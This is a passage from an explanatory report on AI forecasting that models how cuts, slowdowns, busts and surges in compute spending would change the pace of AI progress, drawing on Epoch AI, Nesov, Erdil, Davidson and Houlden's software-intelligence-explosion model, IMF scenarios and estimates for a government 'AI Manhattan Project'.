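| No cut | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Divide the stock by ten | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Keep the stock and slow its growth | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Count each year's training at that year's efficiency | 0.15 | 0.41 |

With the first method for the cut, the developer is still behind its starting point after two years. With the second, it progresses at half speed throughout. In the flow version, progress almost stops at first and then recovers as better algorithms make each remaining FLOP more valuable.

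### The pace after a tenfold cut

The AI Futures group used this equation to estimate how much a tenfold cut in research compute slows AI progress. The cut applies equally to final training, experiments and running AI researchers. The median estimate is about a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% interval from 3.5-fold to eightfold.

The derivation uses only the flow equation and the research equation from earlier. Effective compute *E* grows at the rate *g = T × A / E*, so a tenfold cut in compute *T* immediately makes growth ten times slower. If *T* then stays constant, algorithmic efficiency *A* grows faster than *E* for a while, and *g* rises again until the two grow at the same rate.

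Suppose one developer froze its compute at the original level, another froze its compute at a tenth of that level, and both have settled into this state. The second progresses at 1/*N* the rate of the first. Since *E = T × A / g*, the second needs algorithms *10/N* times as good to reach the same effective compute, *E*. The factor is less than 10 because slower progress gives the second developer more time to train.

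Its algorithms improve more slowly for two reasons. A tenth of the experiment compute slows research by a factor of *10^λ*. Better algorithms are also harder to improve further, which slows it by another *(10/N)^β*. So

*N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β,*

and solving for *N* gives

*N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β)).*

If ideas don't get harder to find (*β* = 0), the slowdown equals the loss of research effort, a factor of *10^λ*. As *β* becomes very large, algorithms can hardly make up for missing compute, and the slowdown approaches a factor of ten. The formula doesn't depend on the level of capability, so the slowdown should be about the same early and late in the process.

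The results for some plausible values are:

| Effect of experiment compute | *β* = 0.3 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.40 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| *λ* = 0.65 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The lower value of *λ* corresponds to an estimate, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. The higher value is the AI Futures Model's default exponent for experiment compute, which applies when AI has made coding so plentiful that only compute limits experiments.

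The full simulations agree reasonably well with the formula. With median parameters, the slowdown varies only between 5.2 and about 6 depending on when the cut happens. A cut two years before the Automated Coder, when people still do much of the research, gives about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software is improving now. If software has improved quickly with the inputs available, ideas can't have been getting much harder to find, so *β* is lower and the slowdown is smaller.

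The model probably overestimates how fast a developer with less compute would progress, because it treats all AI progress as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, for instance to use a new architecture, and rebuilding effective compute from nothing takes much longer with a tenth of the chips. A real cut might therefore slow progress by somewhat more than a factor of six.

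The sixfold figure describes the pace of progress after a cut, not a shift in a forecast date. It compares two developers whose compute and staff stay frozen, one at the old level and one with a tenth of the compute. If the first would reach two milestones a year apart, the second would reach them about six years apart. Compute keeps growing in a normal forecast and may start growing again after a funding crash, so a forecaster has to specify both paths to find the new arrival date. The delay in the earlier table is only 1.8 years because spending there starts growing again immediately.

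### Could AI researchers do without more compute?

The strongest challenge to these results is that AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Millions of AI researchers working without rest might find better algorithms on existing chips, and software progress could then speed up even if spending stopped growing. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't happen, so their rule applies at most until one begins.

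Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after AI can fully automate AI research. They keep compute constant and use the same research equation as Whitfill and colleagues' version with labour. If *α* is the weight of labour in research, and better software provides proportionally more AI labour, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *A^(λα − β)*. Progress accelerates if

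*r = λα/β*

is greater than one. Each improvement then adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates. They expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster initially. In their simulations, there is a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little faith in the exact numbers.

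If they are right, freezing AI budgets after that point would do little to stop progress. But their median of 1.2 is close to the dividing line, and the estimates Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI fall below it. With *λ/β* at about 0.95 and *α* at about 0.67, *r* is 0.64, so progress without more compute would slow over time.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. The AI Futures group estimates that since January 2023 OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and its experiment compute about 3.7-fold. With a labour weight of 0.67 in research, *r* is about 1.6 if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year over that period, a median estimate from the same group. It is 0.85 if efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' central figure. The dividing line, *r* = 1, corresponds to growth of about 4.4-fold a year, which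 is well inside Whitfill and colleagues' confidence interval.

Even a good measurement of past progress might mislead, because researchers have had more compute every year. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They measured that effort by the number of human researchers, so some of the progress they attribute to people may have come from larger experiments.

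Some algorithms may also have become useful only because bigger computers arrived, and that source of progress would disappear if compute stopped growing. Image recognition gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. OpenAI found that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI, which didn't fix the level of performance, estimated a doubling time of nine months. Using the 16-month figure lowers an estimate of *r* from 3 to 1.7.

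Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* centers the dispute on a related question: whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test thousands of ideas with little compute. If the most important advances show their value only at large scale, compute would limit progress no matter how many researchers there were.

The equation itself could be wrong too. In Davidson and Houlden's version, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that it can't, which it ranks among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The alternative is a formula in which labour *L* and compute *K* substitute for each other only imperfectly:

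*pace of progress = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ).*

When *ρ* is zero, the formula reduces to Davidson and Houlden's assumption. When it is negative, no amount of labour can push progress past a maximum speed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with *ρ* = −0.2 and *α* = 0.5, with labour and compute both starting at one. A thousandfold increase in labour then makes progress about ten times faster, and the limit is 32 times today's speed. With *ρ* = −1, the limit is only twice today's speed.

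Economists usually estimate *ρ* from how companies respond to prices. If salaries rise relative to the cost of chips and companies buy many more chips per researcher, the two substitute well. But in AI, companies may buy more chips per researcher because the models they experiment on keep getting larger, so the same data could reflect a need for compute that hiring more researchers can't meet.

There is also good reason to doubt a low ceiling. If a laboratory had today's chips but researchers who thought a thousand times more slowly, applying the formula there with *ρ* = −1 would imply that better researchers could at most double its speed. Today's laboratories, with the same chips, could then be only about twice as fast, which seems far too low. Defending a low ceiling requires arguing that extra thinking was valuable up to roughly the present level and becomes almost worthless beyond it.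 That could be true if today's laboratories already use their chips close to the limit, but it needs evidence.

Better researchers can also get more from the same number of experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. In the model, the compute bottleneck limits the gains from coding, so even unlimited AI coding can increase research effort at most about 15-fold. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable and has no such limit, so it can accelerate progress by itself if it improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of simulations.

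The evidence about taste is thin. The developers asked AI researchers how much faster algorithms would improve if everyone had the taste of the field's best researchers instead of median taste, and settled on a factor of 3.7. It is even less certain how quickly AI's taste will improve. Lifland also suspects that the model overstates the bottleneck in one respect, because companies with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute.

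By 2026, AI systems had made some contributions to algorithms. METR (2026) cites examples such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, and AI-assisted improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. But the importance of these contributions relative to human work is hard to judge, and people are more likely to report successes than failures. Faster growth in capabilities would be broader evidence, but analysts could assess it only after a new model had appeared, and they would first have to subtract the effects of human research and additional training compute.

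A spending cut can slow algorithmic progress even if *r* is well above one, because AI researchers run on chips. If the number a company can run is proportional to its compute, a tenfold cut in compute leaves it with a tenth of the AI labour as well as a tenth of the experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the combined research input then falls tenfold whatever the weight of labour. Progress could still accelerate afterwards, but from a much slower pace. Full automation might therefore allow rapid progress without additional compute, but losing existing compute could still slow developers down.

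Davidson and Houlden's main simulation begins once AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, which is later than some milestones that forecasters count as arrival, such as the Automated Coder. A slump that begins several years before such a milestone would slow the progress that leads to automated research, at a point when AI can do only part of the work.

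## Spending slowdowns: which paths are assumed and why

Forecasters have given several reasons why spending on AI compute might slow, and each implies a different path. If projects take longer as they get bigger, growth declines gradually. If investors reach the limit of what they will risk, spending rises on schedule and then levels off. A crash would cut spending within a year. Even forecasters who agree that a slowdown is coming therefore predict very different delays in AI's arrival.

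### Bigger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, start from lead times, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A developer that needs less than $30 million worth of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year. At $3 billion the developer needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion it needs a very large one or a new power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho average these uneven steps into a rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

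Paying for every stage at once would avoid most of the waiting, but Edelman and Ho think investors won't do it because nobody knows what the returns will be. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one stage, wait until the developer has built the cluster, trained a model and sold access to it, and then decide whether the revenue justifies the next stage. A longer lead time therefore delays both the chips and the evidence investors need for that decision.

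OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves it to around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would seem to add less than two years, since $1 trillion is only 67 times $15 billion. The delay is longer because the waits accumulate. One way to reproduce it is to suppose that a 2.2-fold increase takes one year today and 1 + *x* years once the stock has grown by *x* OOM. The stock then grows by

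*0.34 / (1 + x)* OOM a year.

Growth falls to half its present rate after one tenfold increase and to a third after two, so the stock takes about ten years to reach $1 trillion instead of five.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Edelman and Ho say at the end of their post that lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although they use a full year elsewhere. By the same hand calculation, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2034 with eight months and in 2032 with four. Developers can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. The rule also applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, not its largest training run. The largest run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer gave training a larger share of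 its chips.

### Budgets that stop growing

Vladimir Nesov expects a sharper slowdown. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he calculates that the computing speed of the largest training system rises 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for 1.4-fold a year, and bigger budgets account for the rest. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the one that OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 costs $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs keep rising 2.35-fold a year, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but he thinks the cost probably can't reach the 2030 figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

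Once budgets stop growing, only cheaper compute is left, and growth drops to 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects training compute to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and then to need another 22 years to repeat that. (He also expects developers to run short of natural text around the same time, so the later compute might achieve less.)

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, treats revenue as the limit and gets a more gradual slowdown. He estimates that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if its trend continued, but few industries keep growing so fast. Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then its growth slowed about tenfold. For AI, Erdil assumes that the growth rate falls by around 30% with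 each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2.0, and the first five take eleven and a half years in total. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years away.

The table applies the three slowdowns to the earlier illustrative example. Spending contributes 0.40 OOM a year in that example, which happens to be close to Nesov's 0.37. The table assumes spending follows the stock of compute in the first row and revenue in the second. As before, algorithmic progress depends on compute growth only in the "linked" columns. All figures are delays in years.

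| Path of spending | 4 OOM, independent | 4 OOM, linked | 12 OOM, independent | 12 OOM, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Growth falls 30% with each doubling | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 17 |
| Two more years of growth, then none | 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 27 |

For the nearer threshold, the three paths give similar delays if algorithms keep improving at the old pace. If they don't, a complete stop causes a much longer delay than a gradual decline.

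### How much revenue is enough?

Nesov's argument depends on how large AI revenue is by the end of the decade. Erdil put the whole industry's revenue at low tens of billions of dollars a year in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, the largest developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. If industry revenue starts at $20 billion and doubles every year, it reaches $640 billion by spring 2030, and a $770 billion training system would cost more than a year's revenue. If it triples every year, it reaches nearly $5 trillion, and the system would cost about two months' revenue.

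So the funding limit is serious if revenue doubles each year and barely matters if it triples. The two paths would already be far apart by autumn 2026, with revenue running at a little under $60 billion a year if it doubled annually and a little over $100 billion if it tripled. Reported revenue near or above the higher figure would count against Nesov's premise, though revenue would also have to keep tripling for several more years.

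*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital spending is about $765 billion in 2026. The whole industry is therefore already spending roughly the price of Nesov's single system for 2030. In the same model, spending rises to $1.6 trillion by 2031, so one such system would take nearly half of that year's total. This baseline implies growth of only 16% a year, which is itself a marked slowdown.

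Using revenue to predict investment is circular, because investment also affects revenue. Erdil calculated in 2025 that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips. If that still holds, a slump in chip purchases would also slow revenue growth, which would give investors less reason to invest again. At that rate, a company would need four and a half years to earn back Nesov's figure of about $45,000 per H100, including the building and networking, before paying for electricity and staff.

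### The case for scaling until 2030

Epoch AI has also made the opposite case. Its 2024 study examined power, chip production, data and communication delays inside training clusters, and found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, but suggested that a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year could help convince investors.

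*AI in 2030* goes further and argues that the funding will probably be available. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the report expects this to continue until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP on a cluster costing around $200 billion. It cites revenue growth and companies' existing plans for the next generation of clusters, which extend to 2028. Those plans are also some evidence against Edelman and Ho, since companies seem willing to commit to the next cluster before they know what the last one will earn. For 2029 and 2030, though, the report's only evidence is the revenue trend.

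Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP applies to the compute for one training run. A $200 billion cluster would cost close to that much, but a developer can use it for several years and many purposes. Epoch AI expects developing an individual model to cost only billions of dollars when the cost of the hardware is spread over the hardware's lifetime. A modeller who enters the price of the cluster as the cost of the run would make spending reach the ceiling much too early.

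The forecasts of Nesov and Epoch AI imply almost the same amount of compute in 2030, though Nesov's path rises faster and levels off sooner. Nesov expects the systems of 2028 to support runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growth of 1.4-fold a year would bring that to 10²⁹ by 2030, which is Epoch AI's figure. The disagreement that matters for arrival dates is about the 2030s, which *AI in 2030* doesn't cover.

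Epoch AI names three kinds of events that could credibly break the trend: investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly, chips or electricity run short, or AI takes over enough of the research to speed up progress. If capabilities stalled, companies might stop paying for larger training runs and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply. Total AI investment might still hold up quite well, so a forecaster who watches only that total could miss the slowdown in training runs.

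### A slowdown that forecasters expected in 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022) had already given a similar warning in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they predicted that the growth of training compute would soon break down. They started from OpenAI's finding that the compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. At cloud prices of the time, a run on that trend would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass GDP only eleven months after that.

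Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. They also expected shortages of chips and trouble coordinating so many processors. They thought further progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and that governments should therefore emphasise training researchers more than buying compute.

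They were right that the 3.4-month doubling time would not last. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), when the trend predicted 20,000. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later follow-up, also found that the compute of the largest models was growing more slowly in the early 2020s. The trend implied a run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first model Epoch AI recorded above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, about three years later.

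But developers did not turn away from compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and by 2025 the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. An extrapolation that ends in an impossibly large sum shows that growth has to slow at some point, but not by how much. Nesov's argument has a similar gap, because budgets that can't grow 2.35-fold a year could still grow half as fast.

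### A bust like the one after 2000

None of these paths includes a crash, although the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has discussed the possibility several times. Reuters' *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis* (2025) reports that the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thinks a crash like the dot-com bust is possible but less likely to bring down the wider economy. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), the IMF found that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% in the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000.

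The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI share prices fall moderately and credit tightens. Global growth is then 0.4% lower than in the baseline. In a timeline model that ties its spending cap to output, that would delay arrival by only about a day. But the scenario gives almost no information about how far training budgets would fall, which a timeline model needs as an input.

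The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, adds that competition could reduce the profits investors expect from AI, and that investment could then fall even if AI raises productivity. GATE can't easily represent this, because its planner counts the benefits of AI to everyone, regardless of which company earns them. No such fall had happened by July, when the IMF was still describing a rapid acceleration in AI investment, according to *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026).

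One way to size a bust is to ask how many years of growth it would undo. In the example, spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate *AI in 2030* gives for the cost of training frontier models, so a 60% cut takes budgets back only one year. If a bust in 2026 undid the whole AI boom, as if the dot-com rise between 1995 and 2000 had been completely reversed, budgets would fall fortyfold, to their 2022 level. It is better to treat that as an extreme case than as a forecast.

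The other is the slower growth that followed. Internet revenue grew about a tenth as fast after 2000 as before. If growth in AI spending slowed by the same factor, it would fall from 0.40 to 0.04 OOM a year. Revenue is an imperfect guide to investment because investment usually swings more, but it shows how long the slower period can last. The table gives the delays in years, calculated with the formulas for level and growth shocks. It also includes a mixed case in which budgets fall by three quarters, stay flat for three years and then grow at the old rate.

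| Bust | 4 OOM, independent | 4 OOM, linked | 12 OOM, independent | 12 OOM, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets return to last year's level | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Budgets return to their level of 2022 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Budgets fall by three quarters, then three flat years | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Growth slows tenfold for good | 2.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 23 |

A fortyfold cut delays AI by less than a permanent slowdown does, as long as growth resumes right after the cut. Forecasters therefore mainly need to estimate how quickly growth would return. Erdil says AI might recover better than the internet did, partly because output from automation can pay for more chips. He doesn't expect this to speed up growth much until AI has automated a good part of the economy, which would be too late to help in a bust in the next few years.

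### What would soften a bust

The second table probably overstates the effect of a sudden cut, because it assumes a developer's compute falls as fast as its budget. Chips already bought keep working. At the 30% annual depreciation in GATE, a company that bought nothing for two years would still have 49% of its chips, a loss of 0.31 OOM. If a developer goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy or rent its chips.

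A developer with fewer chips can also train on them for longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest runs currently last 100 days and that the practical maximum is about nine months. Developers avoid very long runs because a competitor who starts later can overtake them with better chips and algorithms. This risk would be smaller in a slump with slower progress. Going from 100 days to nine months multiplies a run's compute by 2.7, slightly more than enough to offset a 60% budget cut.

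Compute might also become cheaper. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expects Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would lower the cost of data centres by 30% to 60%. With a 60% reduction, a developer whose budget fell by 60% could still buy as much compute as before. Nesov replied that this could happen only once, and that it would shorten his 22-year wait by less than three years. It would offset the effects of a bust much more than those of a long plateau.

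In the mixed case, the bust reduces spending by 1.8 OOM. Longer training runs could recover up to 0.43 OOM, and cheaper chips 0.15 to 0.40 OOM. If algorithms improve independently, the delay would then be 1.0 to 1.2 years instead of 1.8. This somewhat overstates the recovery, since training runs would probably have become longer without a bust too.

Even if total investment fell sharply, one company with steady profits from other products could keep paying for the largest training run, and so keep AI progress nearly on the forecast schedule. The industry now has less of this protection. The IMF reports that companies are using more debt to pay for the expansion, that many important AI firms aren't publicly traded, and that frequently replacing chips will squeeze profits. If the leading developer depends on outside investors, a crash could cut funding for the largest run especially sharply.

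Lead times delay the effects of both a crash and a recovery. If spending crashed, developers would probably finish many of the clusters already under construction, so compute might keep growing for a year or two. Developers also need time to learn how to use larger systems, which adds another lag. The commenter under Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. A milestone two or three years away might therefore arrive on time despite a crash. After a recovery, however, developers would have to wait just as long for new data centres.

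### Scenarios that change several inputs at once

Some forecasts include "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios. Like GATE's presets, these usually change other inputs along with investment, so they don't isolate its effect. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecasts how many notable models will exceed a given amount of training compute, which matters for laws that regulate models above a threshold. Its scenarios differ in three inputs, shown here for 2030 with the results.

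| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Companies finish the clusters they have begun and then stop expanding. The final count of large models is about a quarter of the median, but the funding slump is not the only reason. The scenario also has fewer than half as many notable models and only three near the frontier, and both changes would lower the count even if nobody cut the budget for the largest cluster.

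Epoch AI separates these effects by changing one input at a time. Investment matters, but less than the total number of models or the way compute is distributed among them. This comparison is hard to interpret because the text gives a range for investment that spans a factor of about 300 in 2030, while the scenario values differ by a factor of 33. The investment figures also reflect electricity limits as well as investors' willingness to pay, because Epoch lowered the median from $300 billion and the aggressive figure from $2 trillion after calculating that the original scenarios would need too much electricity.

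The date of the first model above a high threshold isolates the effect of spending better than the count does, because that model is likely to be at or near the frontier however many smaller ones exist. The first models above 10²⁸ FLOP appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one. The shifts in the illustrative example are similar in size. A fall in spending from $200 billion to $30 billion, or 0.82 OOM, delays arrival by about ten months, and a rise to $1 trillion brings it forward by about eight. Both shifts are much smaller than the gap between 61 and 528 models suggests.

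A forecast can also include investment in a single growth rate without stating it separately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that the world's AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3 and a projected rate of 3.4. The projected rate is the product of growth in the number of chips (1.35), chip efficiency (1.65) and the share of chips used for AI (1.5). A commenter under Nesov's post uses the same three numbers, but with 1.35 for better hardware and 1.65 for chip production. The product is the same, but if a funding crash stopped growth in both chip numbers and AI's share, compute would still grow by 65% a year with Kumar and Manning's labels and by only 35% with the commenter's.

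## Spending surges: private booms and state programmes

By July 2026, the most expensive AI training run with a published cost estimate had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. This comparison comes from Dror Poleg's chart of record training costs, which uses Epoch AI's database of models and adjusts costs to 2023 dollars. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and for the largest run of 2023 lie between $50 million and $61 million, so the record is now about $500 million to $600 million. The record cost has doubled about once a year.

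Cotra's path has a $1 billion training run in 2025 and a $1.3 billion run in 2026 (about $1.5 billion in 2023 dollars), nearly three times the actual record. Her path was already too high in 2020. She expected a $20 million run by the end of that year, allowing for undisclosed runs, but GPT-3 cost only about $4.6 million. The error hardly affects her median date of 2052. If spending starts at a third of her level and grows at her rate, it reaches the 1% ceiling around 2051 instead of 2047, still just before her median. Actual costs are also growing much faster than she assumed. If they keep doubling every year, they will overtake her path in early 2029.

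The Direct Approach was too low before its revision and too high afterwards. At the central growth rates, the largest run of 2026 costs about $0.26 billion in the old version and $1.6 billion in the new one. The old figure is about half the actual record and the new one about three times as high, so the old version was slightly closer. This fits the worry that a trend for all significant runs overstates growth at the top. (The tournament forecasters in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* expected much less, with medians of $35 million to $60 million for 2024.)

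The actual record could be higher than the chart shows, because the chart covers only models with a published estimate, and outsiders know little about the largest closed models since early 2025. Epoch's estimates also spread the price of the chips over their useful life. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubles the cost on average. At those rates, Cotra's figure for 2026 would be only about 40% too high.

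### A run, a laboratory and an industry

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the huge growth in data centres. This is generous, because the post defines willingness to spend as company spending on chips and data centres, while Cotra's input was the cost of a single training run, which can grow at a very different rate.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving users, has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend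 $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

A training run that matched the current cost record would use about 1% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. The bill tripled in a year while the record for a single run has been doubling, so most of the new money must be going to experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Projecting only the cost of the largest run would therefore underestimate the growth in experiment compute, while applying the bill's growth rate to that run would overestimate how fast training grows.

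Capital spending is larger still, because it pays for chips and buildings that many companies will use for years. The five largest US technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion.

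Forecasters express all of these amounts as shares of GDP, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Share of US GDP | Where it belongs in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5–0.6 billion | 0.002% | Spending and ceilings in Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach |
| OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% | Training and experiment compute in the AI Futures Model |
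| AI capital spending worldwide, annual rate in 2026 | Almost $1 trillion | 3% | World compute investment in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model |

Cotra's ceiling, now about $305 billion, applies to the first row, so the last row does not breach it despite being three times as large. The ceiling is more than 500 times the cost of the largest run. The Direct Approach's median ceiling, about $180 billion in 2026, is more than 300 times that cost. If costs keep doubling every year, spending will reach the lower ceiling around the end of 2034, about four years later than on the revised central path.

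The models that use industry-wide spending assumed too little of it. GATE starts with spending of $200 billion a year. In Davidson's model, world spending on AI compute grows by 26% a year after the wake-up, while the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Using 70% instead would raise growth in his simple version from 0.40 to 0.53 orders of magnitude a year once the largest run has reached its maximum share of the world's chips. A remaining gap of two orders of magnitude would then take 3.8 years to close instead of five.

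Spending has outpaced even recent forecasts. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Spending in 2026 is approaching his figure for 2027. His chip forecast was closer, at least for 2025. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100s by the end of that year, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million.

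### Growth that comes from a rising share

OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's. By Epoch AI's estimates, the company roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the last two years, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reached 12 gigawatts, its capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, and better chips would make its computing power grow faster than that.

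Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the existing supply, which can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

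In the earlier illustrative example, suppose that a rising share contributes 0.125 OOM of the yearly growth in spending (the difference between quadrupling and tripling), and that the share stops rising after five years. The arrival date of a threshold four OOM away doesn't change, but one twelve OOM away arrives a year later than a simple extrapolation of the boom implies.

The boom's direct effect on arrival dates is also smaller than one might expect from the sums involved. Spending in the example already grows 2.5-fold a year, so if it triples in each of two years instead, developers gain only 0.16 OOM and AI arrives about two months earlier.

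### What an "AI Manhattan Project" could buy

A government might spend more than private investors would, or use existing chips differently. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but did not name a sum. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how such a project could work, starts with security rather than funding. It argues that private laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones.

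In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the possible scale of a US government project that takes over the private sector's AI resources. They assumed that its spending on compute would reach a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They put those peaks at 0.4% and 0.8% (the Apollo figure covers NASA's whole budget), or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. They also assumed political support and ample money, and weren't predicting that the project would happen.

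Berg and Ho calculate that a government spending $244 billion a year for three years could carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about two years ahead of the trend. They assume that 80% of the money goes to hardware and that each year's chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar than the previous year's. All the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles the rate.

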